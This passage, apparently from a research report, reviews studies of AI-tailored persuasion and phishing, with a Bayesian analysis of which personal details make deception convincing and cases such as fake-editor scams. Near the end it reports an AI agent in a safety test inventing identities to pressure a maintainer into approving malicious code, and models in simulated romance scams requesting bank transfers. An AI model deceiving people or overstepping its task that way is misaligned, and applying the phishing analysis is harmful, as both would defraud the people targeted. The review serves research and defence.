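The fairer comparison at TU Braunschweig gives an odds ratio of 1.87 for clicks, or 0.34 standard deviations. In the Levers study, tailoring added 0.43 points to the change in opinions. Assuming opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points, that is about 0.02 standard deviations, or an odds ratio of 1.03. The effect would still be small if the standard deviation were 15 or 35 points. With the 25-point assumption, the effect on clicks is about 20 times as large as the effect on opinions.

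The choice of units can confuse the comparison, but it doesn't create the gap between the two studies, which remains when tailoring is compared with the message's whole effect. Without the email there would be no clicks, so the click rate is the email's entire effect, and tailoring increased it by almost 80%. In the Levers study, tailoring accounted for only about a twentieth of the average conversation's effect.

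### Opinions, ratings and actions

If the effect of tailoring depends on how much effort a request takes, tailoring should help most with quick, trivial acts. The largest body of evidence on this predates LLMs. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 702 experiments, with about 206,000 participants, on messages matched to people's goals, values or other motives. For example, an appeal for volunteers might stress useful contacts when addressing people who want to network, and the benefit to society when addressing altruistic people.

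Matched messages had an advantage of 0.43 standard deviations in changing attitudes, 0.39 in changing intentions and 0.36 in changing observed behavior. The advantage was much smaller for self-reported behavior, at 0.15. Opinions therefore responded to matching about as much as observed behavior did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that opinions resist tailoring.

These averages come from different experiments, so those that measured behavior may have differed in other ways. The results also varied widely, and Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues would expect a new experiment's result to fall between a loss of about 0.8 standard deviations and a gain of about 1.8. They note that earlier reviews, mostly of messages matched to traits such as age or beliefs about health, usually found effects below 0.2. Motives may be more useful to a persuader than demographic facts.

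The Levers finding that information matters far more than tailoring may not carry over to requests to do something. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI persuasion made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. Instructing the AI to provide information about the issue had a relatively larger effect on attitudes than on behavior. How much people learned was strongly associated with changes in their attitudes, but not with whether they acted.

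AI can increase donations without choosing a different strategy for each person. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professional canvassers in 2026, the AI used one preset strategy, explaining what a donation would achieve, though it could adapt to each person's replies. It increased the share of a £1 bonus that people donated by 14.7 percentage points more than the canvassers did.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested how tailoring affects small donations. In two experiments, each with about 650 Americans, participants read six social media posts from cancer charities and divided a bonus of ten cents between themselves and the charities. GPT-4.5 or a human had written each post for a general audience, for people who shared the reader's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, or for a different kind of person. The model's instructions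 differed only in the description of the audience, so the experiments isolated the effect of tailoring well for the model's posts.

In the first experiment, tailored posts did not raise significantly larger donations than generic ones. In the second, they received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts, a gain of 23%, or 0.12 standard deviations. The model's posts were the same in both experiments, but the human-written posts were new, and this time the tailored ones came from people writing for their own demographic group. Better human writing may explain why only the second experiment found a gain. However, there was no clear statistical evidence that the gain depended on who wrote the posts, so chance may also have contributed.

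Because the bonus was fixed and the six posts appeared together, a tailored post could gain money that would otherwise have gone to the other five. The experiment therefore shows which appeal people preferred, but not that tailoring made them give more overall.

In the second experiment, readers rated the model's tailored and generic posts as almost equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), although tailored posts as a whole received more money. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), an earlier set of studies with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, found the opposite pattern. In it, 320 people each saw one phone advertisement and one speech about climate change. They rated messages that matched their personality or politics as more effective, but were not willing to spend or donate significantly more.

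Matz and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the model wrote an advertisement for each of 297 people, based on that person's most pronounced personality trait. People who first saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would spend $117 more on the trip than people who first saw a generic one. For sneakers, the difference was $5 and could be due to chance. This design isolated the effect of tailoring fairly well, but the sums were hypothetical. The advantage of tailoring was larger for ratings than for money in one set of studies and smaller in the other, so the results don't consistently show that responses requiring little commitment are the easiest to change.

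Phishing experiments also count against this explanation. Indiana University students were far more likely to hand over a password, which is not a trivial act, when the request used a friend's name. The email from a supervisor also had a larger advantage for data entry than for clicks.

### What the tailored message competes with

In research on exercise, the measured effect of tailoring depends on what the tailored message is compared with, even when the request stays the same. *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages* reports that tailored messages made people significantly more active in all six studies that compared them with no message or with one about something else. They did so in only one of the six studies that compared them with a generic message about exercise, although three more favored tailoring without reaching significance. There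 are few studies, but they suggest that much of the apparent benefit of tailoring can come from sending any relevant message.

Comparing a matched message with a mismatched one is even more misleading. In the 702 experiments, matched messages outperformed generic ones by about 0.35 standard deviations and outperformed messages that conflicted with the reader's motives by about 0.63. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, report two experiments showing that a mismatched message can reduce persuasion. If a researcher compares a cyclist's responses to an appeal written for cyclists and one written for golfers, the difference combines the benefit of the matched appeal with the harm of the mismatched one.

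In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed 400 people one-line advertisements for a fictional phone, written by either GPT-3.5 or people and aimed at readers high in openness or neuroticism. Readers whose personality matched GPT-3.5's openness advertisement rated the product at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for other readers. They also reported more intention to buy it (4.14 against 3.69) and to find out more (4.33 against 3.73). The neuroticism advertisement did slightly worse with matching readers than with others, but the difference was not significant.

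The phone advertisement study didn't isolate the effect of tailoring, because it had no generic advertisement and compared different readers of the same text. Open-minded people may just like new phones. Simchon and colleagues compared real political advertisements that matched readers' openness more or less closely, and measured only how persuasive readers found them.

The choice of comparison also affects how to read a prominent result favoring AI tailoring. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after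 the debate.

People who debated GPT-4 when it was given these facts had 81.2% higher odds of ending in greater agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human who wasn't (95% interval, 26.0% to 160.7%). That figure combines any effect of tailoring with the effect of debating an AI model instead of a human. Human opponents who received the facts did no better than those who didn't.

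The effect of tailoring is the difference between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. The odds were 48.7% higher with the facts, with an interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues first reported this difference as statistically significant, but withdrew the claim in *Author Correction* (2026) after fixing a calculation error. The interval includes both the tiny effect in the Levers study and the much larger one at TU Braunschweig, so the experiment can't show which is more typical.

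A later experiment suggests that GPT-4's success in those debates doesn't extend to written arguments. Dalmiere and colleagues chose ten of the issues on which opinions had moved most and gave 835 Americans texts about them. GPT-4's tailored texts changed opinions no more than neutral texts did. No participant read an untailored argument by GPT-4, so the experiment doesn't show how much the tailoring contributed.

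Pooling studies with such different designs does not solve the problem. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined 12 results that compared LLMs with human persuaders. The average difference was close to zero, but chance did not account for about three-quarters of the variation between results. The choice of model, the subject and whether the persuader could respond to replies together explained 82% of the differences between studies, but with only 12 results, such a close fit can easily arise by chance. Ten results measured attitudes, and only one each measured intention and behavior, which is too few to test whether the request matters. Only the experiment by Salvi and colleagues used tailoring.

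A weak comparison probably explains part of the gap between the findings on phishing and persuasion, since the generic emails at TU Braunschweig had less appealing subjects than the tailored ones. But it can't explain the result at Indiana University, where only the sender's name changed.

### Tailoring the argument or the reason for contact

Tailoring an argument may change very little of what the reader sees. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. They found that its texts were very similar in length, tone, pronouns and other features with and without the personal facts. By contrast, a phishing email built on the recipient's research can have a different sender, subject and offer from a generic email, which gives the reader much more to react to.

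A persuader can also adapt its manner rather than its arguments. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets talk with a chatbot that argued against opinions they had chosen. In half the conversations, the chatbot received data on the wearer's heart rate and pupil size, and instructions to infer their state and adjust its tone without mentioning the data. Participants did not know about this in the first two of their four conversations.

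In those two conversations, participants rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Across all four, their opinions moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position when it was adaptive than when it was ordinary (interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved at least one point that way in 25 of 47 conversations with the adaptive chatbot and 12 of 46 with the ordinary one (estimated odds ratio 3.20). At face value, tailoring affected opinions here more than it affected clicks at TU Braunschweig.

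Wei and colleagues introduced the sensor data and the instruction together, so they didn't isolate the effect of the data. The adaptive chatbot also asked fewer questions. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% for the ordinary chatbot. Participants may have been responding to a more assertive style that would have worked without any sensors. Giving the chatbot the same instruction with somebody else's heart rate would show whether the data mattered.

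The table puts the main comparisons between tailored and untailored messages on the same scale. The figures for Indiana University, TU Braunschweig, the debates and the headset study were converted from odds ratios, and those for the Levers study use the assumed standard deviation of 25 points.

| Experiment | People | What was tailored | What people were asked for | Advantage in standard deviations | 95% interval |
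|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana University | 581 | Sender's name | A password | 1.43 | 1.10 to 1.75 |
| Wei and colleagues | 24 | Tone | An opinion | 0.64 | 0.22 to 1.06 |
| TU Braunschweig | 3,724 | Sender and invitation | A click | 0.34 | 0.14 to 0.55 |
| Matz and colleagues, Rome | 297 | Advertisement | A hypothetical price | 0.24 | 0.01 to 0.47 |
| Salvi and colleagues | 300 | Argument | An opinion | 0.22 | −0.02 to 0.45 |
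| Matz and colleagues, sneakers | 297 | Advertisement | A hypothetical price | 0.17 | −0.06 to 0.40 |
| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | 642 | Charity appeal | A few cents | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.21 |
| Levers study | 76,977 | Argument | An opinion | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |

What the target is asked to do does not explain why some effects are larger than others. Effects on opinions rank both near the top and at the bottom, and the largest effect is on the most demanding request. Among the studies of arguments, appeals and tone, the smallest study found the largest effect and the largest study found the smallest, so chance may account for much of the size of some of the larger effects.

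The two phishing experiments don't fit this pattern, because they are fairly large and still found substantial effects. In both, tailoring changed who seemed to be writing or why. The reason for contact is therefore the most promising explanation for the gap, with the weak generic emails at TU Braunschweig as a partial explanation. The support is indirect, because none of these experiments varied the reason for contact separately from the request.

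### An experiment that would decide

To find out whether the request changes the effect of tailoring, researchers would have to hold everything else constant. They could recruit people who agree to receive test messages at some point over several months, build one profile of each person, and have the same model write every message. Each person would get a randomly chosen message, either tailored or generic, asking them to open a page, donate part of a small payment or reconsider an opinion. All the messages would have the same sender, length and quality of writing, and the researchers would have to make the generic ones as appealing as they could.

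Opinions are awkward to include because people who ignore a message don't reveal whether they agree with it. Researchers would need to ask everyone about the issue later, in a separate survey that didn't mention the message.

Such an experiment is feasible. Suppose that without tailoring 6% of people would click and 30% would agree with the opinion, and that tailoring changes the odds as it did at TU Braunschweig and in the Levers study. With about 850 people in each of four groups, or 3,400 in all, researchers would then have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two effects. Czybik and colleagues collected more than twice that many email addresses.

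If tailoring works mainly on requests that take little effort, it should raise the odds of a click much more than the odds of a donation or a change of opinion. If the increases are similar, the type of request doesn't explain why the two literatures report different results. Researchers could then put the personal facts in the opening lines of some messages and in the argument of others, and pay half of the recipients to read the messages. If a personal opening helps only with the unpaid recipients, it works by getting attention. If it also helps with the paid ones, it must do something more, such as making the sender easier to believe.

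## Which personal details help a deception and which arouse suspicion

At TU Braunschweig, people with long public profiles clicked on tailored emails half as often as people with short profiles, so knowing more about a target doesn't always help an attacker. *Engineered Persuasion*, a Brigham Young University study, tested this more directly by giving an AI model different amounts of information about the same person.

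### Four levels of workplace detail

The researchers recruited 180 working adults in the United States. Participants typed in their name, employer, job title and responsibilities, the first name of a coworker, and a project the two of them shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each person, two at each of four levels:

- Level 1 used only the employer.
- Level 2 added the person's name and job title.
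- Level 3 added their responsibilities.
- Level 4 added the coworker and the shared project.

Participants knew that all the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100, then chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. The model failed to return four emails, which left 1,436 evaluations.

| Level | Average rating | Would open the link | Rise in rating from level 1 | 95% interval |
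|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.6 | 31.9% | | |
| 2 | 59.5 | 36.4% | 2.9 | −0.6 to 6.4 |
| 3 | 60.7 | 36.3% | 4.1 | 0.6 to 7.6 |
| 4 | 64.3 | 43.0% | 7.6 | 4.1 to 11.1 |

On average, each level added 2.40 points to the rating (interval 1.29 to 3.51) and raised the odds of click intention by 28% (13% to 46%). But adding responsibilities did not raise click intention, and only level 4 produced clearly higher click intention than level 1.

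More detail didn't help with every reader. One participant gave a rating of 100 to an employee benefits notice that used only the employer's name, and 50 to a message that described the participant's responsibilities.

Extra detail also made people less likely to report the email. Among those who would not open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at level 1 to 28% at level 4, while the share who would delete it rose from 14% to 20%. At every level, about half would investigate. Because fewer people also refused to open the link at level 4, reports fell from about 25% of all answers to 16%. If people behave this way at work, a security team would get the fewest warnings about the emails most likely to succeed.

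A survey like this can't show how many people would click in an ordinary inbox. Participants said they would open the link in 37% of cases even though they knew every email was phishing, so some were probably imagining how they would respond if they didn't know. They saw no genuine emails, so the results don't show whether personal details make phishing harder to tell from genuine email. They also had no option to ignore a message, as many people do with unwanted email.

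Participants had supplied the personal facts themselves a few minutes earlier, so the facts were presumably correct and nobody had to wonder how a stranger had learned a coworker's name. An attacker working from web searches would have neither advantage, and some AI-written profiles describe the wrong person. The survey may therefore understate how risky detailed messages are for the attacker.

### A coworker's name

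Level 4 added both a coworker and a project to the details in the lower levels, so the improvement could come from either one or from the combination. To measure the effect of the coworker's name, researchers would have to add it to some messages and change nothing else. GPT-4o also chose a new scenario, tone and sender for each email, so the levels may differ in those ways too.

The researchers later sorted the emails by sender. Emails from a department or organization had an average rating of 55.2, and 31.0% of participants would have opened the link. For emails from a named person, the figures were 59.9 and 35.1%. Both figures were highest, at 65.7 and 47.3%, when a named person mentioned the participant's real coworker, though the model never posed as the coworker.

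All 300 emails in which a named person mentioned the coworker were at level 4, so this comparison mixes the effect of the sender with that of the extra information. Comparing the published figures within level 4 is fairer, because the model always had the same facts at that level. Participants would have opened the link in 142 of those 300 emails (47%), but in only 12 of the other 58 level 4 emails (21%). Those 58 had an average rating of about 57, roughly the same as emails at level 1.

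The advantage of level 4 therefore seems to come entirely from emails in which a named person mentioned the coworker as a kind of introduction. The evidence is weak because 58 emails is a small sample and the model's output, rather than random assignment, determined which emails took this form. Emails from departments may also have contained more suspicious requests. But the pattern fits the Indiana University experiment, in which using a friend's name greatly increased the number of students who gave away their passwords.

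### Jobs, hobbies and possessions

All the details in that survey were about work. The most direct comparison of a hobby with other details is a smaller pilot at the same university, *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Taylor and colleagues, 2024). Each of the 25 participants received 12 printed text messages written for them. Four were about the person's job, four about a hobby and four about something they owned and had recently shown on social media. GPT-4 wrote half of the messages, and students who had studied phishing or deception wrote the rest. Participants ranked the messages from most to least likely to make them click, then marked the point at which they would stop clicking.

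| Subject | Average rank (1 is most convincing) | Would click |
|---|---|---|
| Job | 5.71 | 38% |
| Hobby | 6.66 | 19% |
| Possession | 7.13 | 17% |

The odds of click intention were 2.6 times as high for a job as for a hobby, with an interval from 1.2 to 5.6. The difference in rank between jobs and hobbies could be due to chance, as could the differences between hobbies and possessions on both measures. Fifteen of the 25 participants had ties to the university, and the researchers recruited some of the sample from people they knew. Newer research doesn't settle which details work best. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* lists interests, relationships, locations, events and feelings as separate kinds of detail, but doesn't compare how believable each one made a message.

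Participants' comments suggest why messages based on job details did better. A message about work can ask for something the reader does every day. One person who helped people with records for their job said they would be most likely to respond to a message about that work. A credit union employee said a fraud alert looked just like the ones at work. Several of the hobby messages participants described were offers, which are easier to ignore. As one person put it, "this interests me and it could exist, but I'm not gonna click on it".

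The advantage of messages about jobs may therefore come as much from obligation as from fit. NIST's measure of premise alignment also mixes the two, since it includes worry about not clicking. The cyclist loses nothing by ignoring a shop's offer on tires, but she may feel she has to answer a question from her own club. One participant in the pilot liked a message about a gardening club because they thought it might come from "somebody from our community". To test whether messages about hobbies work less well than messages about jobs, researchers would have to send both offers and requests on each subject.

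### Wrong and outdated details

In the pilot by Francia and colleagues, 17 of the 25 participants said that personal relevance had made a message more convincing. Seventeen also pointed to messages that had put them off by getting details wrong. One message mentioned a colleague who didn't exist, and another offered something to a dancer who had stopped dancing. A hiker noticed a message advertising a good deal on a trail that is free to use.

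Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* made 329 comments on how well a message fitted their work, and 33% were negative. When a message told one participant to bring lesson plans, they replied, "I don't do lesson plans". The survey asked everyone for both good and bad points, so these figures don't show how often ordinary readers would object.

Since the participants had supplied their own details, many of the mistakes must have come from things the model made up. Models invent a great deal. The emails in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* typically named between 17 and 50 people, places, organizations and the like, but only one or two details came from the target's own posts. Readers can't easily tell that a conference organizer doesn't exist, but an invented colleague can arouse suspicion because they know who works in their office.

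In that study, seventy people rated either AI-written emails or real phishing emails, along with some harmless ones. On a five-point scale of suspicion, the AI-written emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. AI-written emails that seemed more personal also seemed less suspicious. Seven of the ten most suspicious were weakly personalized, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. But none of the raters was the target of the email they read, so they couldn't tell which details were false. Their ratings show that invented details can make an email look personal to a stranger, which is much easier than convincing the person the email describes.

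### Why one mistake can outweigh several correct details

Bayes' rule shows why a wrong detail can damage a deception so much. Suppose the cyclist gets a message that appears to come from a coworker and mentions facts about her job. In this example, with invented numbers, a real coworker gets each fact right 99% of the time and a deceiver 80%. The likelihood ratio for a correct fact is 99% divided by 80%, or about 1.24, so it raises the odds that the message is genuine by about a quarter. For a wrong fact, the ratio is 1% divided by 20%, or 0.05, which cuts the odds to a twentieth.

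If the recipient starts with odds of 4 to 1 that a message is genuine, five correct facts raise the odds to 11.6 to 1, a probability of 92%. Four correct facts and one wrong one lower them to 0.47 to 1, or 32%. The deceiver would need about 14 correct facts to offset the mistake.

The number depends on how much she thinks deceivers know:

| Facts she expects deceivers to get right | A correct fact multiplies the odds by | A wrong fact divides the odds by | Correct facts needed to offset one mistake |
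|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 | 90 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 50 | 6 |
| 80% | 1.24 | 20 | 14 |
| 95% | 1.04 | 5 | 39 |

If a reader thinks deceivers know almost nothing about her, each correct personal detail makes her trust a message much more, so two of them make up for a mistake. Once she learns that AI can look up her job in seconds, correct details barely increase her trust, but a mistake still reduces it a good deal.

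If a reader correctly judges how accurate deceivers' research is, each fact a deceiver adds makes the message less believable on average. When deceivers get 80% of facts right, as she expects, a single fact lowers her average belief in a deceptive message from 80% to 70%, because the occasional mistake lowers it more than the correct facts raise it. Extra facts can help the deceiver only if the research is better than she expects. If she expects deceivers to get 10% of facts right and this one gets 95% right, a single fact raises her average belief from 80% to 93%.

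A mistake also arouses more suspicion when the supposed sender ought to know better. If honest strangers get 10% of such facts wrong and deceivers get 20% wrong, a stranger's mistake only halves the odds that the stranger is honest. Someone who poses as a coworker gains the trust a coworker would have, but a mistake is more likely to expose them.

Real readers may not react this strongly, and some won't notice the mistake at all. Neither of the Brigham Young studies compared copies of the same message with and without a wrong fact, so they can't show how much a mistake reduces belief. The closest evidence is the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, in which false facts about the reader weakened political arguments. But those arguments didn't claim to come from someone who knew the reader, so a wrong fact couldn't expose the sender as an impostor.

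### Facts a stranger shouldn't know

A correct detail can still make people suspicious. One participant in the text message pilot distrusted a message about their studio equipment because they had never posted about it online. Another asked, "how did you get my number in the first place?"

This reaction makes sense in Bayesian terms. Honest strangers rarely know about the cyclist's bad knee, but a deceiver who has broken into her chatbot account might, so a stranger's message that mentions the knee is more likely to be deceptive. The same detail would make a message that seemed to come from a close friend more credible, because her friends know about it.

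Research on privacy suggests which facts cause alarm. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what an AI model could infer about them from their own conversations, and the participants rated 215 of these inferences. Average comfort was 4.82 out of 5 for the inferences they found least intrusive and least surprising, 3.17 for those that were intrusive but not surprising, and 1.74 for those that were both intrusive and surprising. In this last group, people objected less to the content of an inference than to how the system could have reached it, a concern that 15 of the 18 raised.

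Mistakes caused discomfort too. Participants rated 22 inferences as inaccurate and uncomfortable, compared with 15 as accurate and uncomfortable. One inference described a lasting habit based on a single request. Comfort also depended on who would use the information, averaging 3.75 for the AI company and 2.58 for advertisers. People might well be even less comfortable with an unknown sender who had no obvious reason to know these things.

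A reader can be disturbed by an email and still believe it, especially if it seems to come from someone with power over them. Monteiro and colleagues studied inferences that people knew came from an AI model, and nobody was trying to deceive them. *Online Behavioral Advertising* (2025), a review of advertising research, cites studies from 2013 to 2015 in which the amount of personalization affected how intrusive an advertisement felt, how vulnerable people felt and how often they clicked. Disliking an intrusive advertisement is also a weaker reaction than suspecting that its sender is lying.

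Mentioning a hobby gives the sender a weaker reason to write, but it may partly make up for this by arousing less suspicion. A cyclist who posts her routes online isn't surprised when strangers know that she rides. A message that mentions her knee or a private conversation with a coworker uses information that fewer people have, but it also makes her wonder where the sender got it.

### Flattery and odd requests

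Excessive praise makes people suspicious. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behavior, most users quickly sensed that exaggerated praise of their personal traits was insincere. Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* complained of messages that were "overly flattering" or "a bit too friendly". But about three-quarters of their comments on benefits, favors, rewards and appeals to the ego were positive, so moderate flattery may well help. In the text message pilot, some people liked rewards that seemed realistic, while one doubted that anybody could be developer of the month four times a year.

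A message on a suitable subject can still fail because of what it asks for or how it arrives. In *Engineered Persuasion*, 76% of the comments about the requested action were negative. Participants treated requests for passwords, sensitive documents or account checks as warning signs, even in emails that looked professional. Comments about how the message arrived were even more negative, with 58 of 62 critical. One participant would have looked for the document in Microsoft Teams instead of following an email link, and another would have expected a phone call.

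A company's internal customs are harder to research than an employee's job title. Its website may list its staff, but it probably doesn't mention that the IT department never asks people to update their own accounts. Someone who has worked there for a week knows more about these customs than an AI model could extract from every public page.

Recipients of real test emails had similar doubts about senders. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, the sender was the most common reason people gave for suspicion, partly because the researchers had to use their own web domain. Personal details persuaded some recipients, one of whom wrote that the email "included relevant information about my research, which made me trust it". But readers can still check the sender's address, however personal the email is.

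The same offer can also attract some readers and make others suspicious. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, some participants clicked because they wanted a coffee chain's gift card, while others refused because they thought the company would never give anything away. Unlike someone writing to thousands of people, an attacker with a single valuable target has to guess how that person will react.

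## Whether tailored AI deception is common outside experiments

Experiments can show that tailored deception works, but not how often criminals use it. A real case is good evidence of that use only if there is proof both that an AI model wrote the message or researched the target and that the message was tailored to its recipient. Many stories about AI scams include proof of only one of these.

### Fake editors looking for new books

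The best-documented examples come from publishing. In early 2026, Victoria Strauss of Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about scams, started getting a stream of reports about emails that seemed to come from editors at major publishers. The supposed editor praised the writer's book and asked about other projects and whether the writer had a literary agent.

Strauss published emails sent to a poet, a journalist and the writer of a thriller set in a prison, among others. Each email discussed the themes of the recipient's book and suggested that the book might suit the publisher. The journalist had covered retirement and long-term care for decades, and the supposed editor claimed to be interested in aging and public policy.

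The details about the book match the writer's interests, and the offer appeals to a dream many writers without a publisher have, that an editor will discover them. The email can therefore seem like overdue good news, though someone who knows the business would find it much less plausible. Strauss says editors at big publishers expect writers to come to them and are extremely unlikely to write out of the blue. One of her readers, who had received two such emails, admitted they might have fallen for the scam without a friend who knew more about agents.

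Nobody mentions money at first. After a few friendly emails, the editor recommends an agent. The agent finds a problem with the writer's manuscript or query letter (a book pitch) and recommends a specialist who will fix it for a fee. According to Strauss, the same scammer or group plays all three parts. By the time the fee comes up, two apparently important people have encouraged the writer, and paying seems like a small final step before a book deal.

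Three writers told Strauss that they had dropped out when the agent appeared, so she tested the scheme herself by submitting a fantasy novel of nearly 600,000 words, with a plot taken from a popular television series about a chemistry teacher who makes drugs. She used her real name and included links to Writer Beware. The agent complained only about the format of her letter. The specialist quoted $700, asked if she could afford it, and promptly sent bank details when Strauss asked to pay by transfer. She went no further. Scammers like bank transfers because victims can't reverse them the way they often can a credit card charge.

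By June 26, Strauss had received nearly 200 reports of this scam, and two or three more were arriving every day. Most of the writers who contacted her had recognized the scam or wanted her to confirm their suspicions, but several had lost money. These reports don't show how often the scam succeeds, because writers who delete the email have no reason to report it and some victims may be too embarrassed to.

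### How likely it is that AI wrote the emails

The emails are obviously tailored, but the use of AI is an inference. Strauss bases it mainly on the way the emails combine a shared template, including identical phrases in several of them, with detailed praise specific to each writer's book.

A person could write these messages by hand, since a book's public description contains most of what the scammer needs. One supposed editor claimed only to have read the description. But writing them by hand would be slow. The expert who wrote tailored emails at TU Braunschweig managed eight or nine an hour, and these scammers write to enough people that some authors get several approaches a day.

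Strauss also meant her absurd submission as a test, because a person paying attention might have broken off contact. This is weaker evidence, since a human scammer who wanted $700 would have no reason to object to a bad novel. Another fake agent told Strauss that submissions were closed, which made her wonder whether a person was monitoring the exchange after all. AI very probably wrote the personalized praise, but it's unclear how much of the later correspondence it handles.

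### When a personal detail becomes a warning sign

The scam keeps changing. By August 2026, according to Writer Beware's *Production Companies, Literary Agents, Foreign Languages*, scammers had also posed as famous authors, book clubs, festivals, radio hosts and film producers. Some had begun writing in German, although all the foreign scams Strauss tracks had previously been in English. An LLM makes each new pretext or language easy to try, as one would expect on the third view.

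Strauss calls these scams a business built on volume, in which only a small fraction of writers need to be fooled. Generic phishing has always worked this way, but these scammers can send tailored messages in bulk. She has repeatedly traced the scams to Nigeria, but unlike the emails Herley studied, they hide their origin behind believable senders. This fits his model if AI has made it easy to correspond with skeptics.

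The volume also works against the scammers. Strauss notes that flattering emails seem less sincere when several similar ones arrive every day. She now advises authors to be especially careful when a stranger lavishly praises their plot and discusses it accurately and at length. Accurate detail becomes a reason for suspicion rather than trust, as Bayes' rule predicts once most deceivers tailor their messages.

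Some of the newer emails contain hardly any tailoring. In one version, a supposed agent admires the writer's work without naming a book, and Strauss has seen the identical text under three agents' names. Another skips the praise and just asks whether the writer has an agent. The scammers may have noticed that detailed praise had started to arouse suspicion, or found that the hope of a book deal was enough by itself. It's impossible to say which version worked better without knowing how many writers answered each.

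### State-linked groups

Companies that run AI models can see what users ask for, so they have more direct evidence of AI use than Strauss does. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed that a North Korean group had used OpenAI's models to identify experts on defense in its region and to draft text that could be used for phishing. An Iranian group had used them to write phishing emails, including one tailored to the shared interest of a group of targets, which was meant to draw prominent feminists to a fake website about feminism.

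Google reported in January 2025 that an Iranian group had used its Gemini model to research defense experts and prepare phishing campaigns. Later that year, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organizations. The group mostly used it to break into computer systems, so the case provides little evidence about tailored deception.

These disclosures show that state-linked groups use AI to study people and write to them. But a record of what someone asked a model to write doesn't show that the message was sent, or that it fooled anyone. Companies also can't report misuse they don't detect, and they can't see what people do with models they run on their own computers.

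State-linked groups also use AI with little tailoring, sending the same content to everyone. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) describes AI copies of trusted news anchors that deliver state propaganda, and groups that flood the internet with AI-made content to wear audiences down.

### An AI agent that deceived people during a test

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that AI agents had tried to deceive real people. The agents were supposed to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

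In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AI was certainly used here, because AISI had records of everything the agents did. The tailoring was limited. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, the agent looked at developers' public profiles and emailed them under false names. But the false claims that AISI and journalists describe were about the code. In one example from The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, a fake account claimed to have checked the code and found it safe, and another thanked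 it for the review. This suited maintainers, who rely on other people's reviews, but it didn't draw on anyone's hobbies or personal life.

The incident is also a poor guide to how often such deception happens. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge in the intended way. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they aren't independent examples. AISI isn't sure when the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

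Experts disagree about what the incident means. In Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that agents told to hack did so, and she worries more about people who deliberately equip agents to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, takes the behavior itself very seriously because it has appeared in models from several developers. The Record reports that AISI has started checking about 40,000 older test records for similar behavior, which should give a better idea of how rare it is, at least in testing.

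### Demonstrations without victims

In April 2026, the WIRED reporter Will Knight let several AI models try to scam him. DeepSeek-V3, a model that anyone can download, wrote a message that praised his newsletter and mentioned a topic he had covered. *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the test used a platform from Charlemagne Labs and also included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. Some models were convincing and adapted as the conversation went on, while others failed or refused to continue.

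This case certainly involved both AI and tailoring, but Knight knew about the test, so he couldn't be fooled the way an unsuspecting person could. The test shows that models could write such messages, but not that criminals send them. The three models named all date from 2024, so newer ones can probably do better.

A more systematic demonstration followed in December. EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) describes how researchers John Francis, Jonathan Bright and John D. Gallacher ran 190 simulated romance scams with 19 models. In 21 runs (11%), the model emailed a request for a bank transfer, with payment details. All 21 involved open models, although the tests also included closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service.

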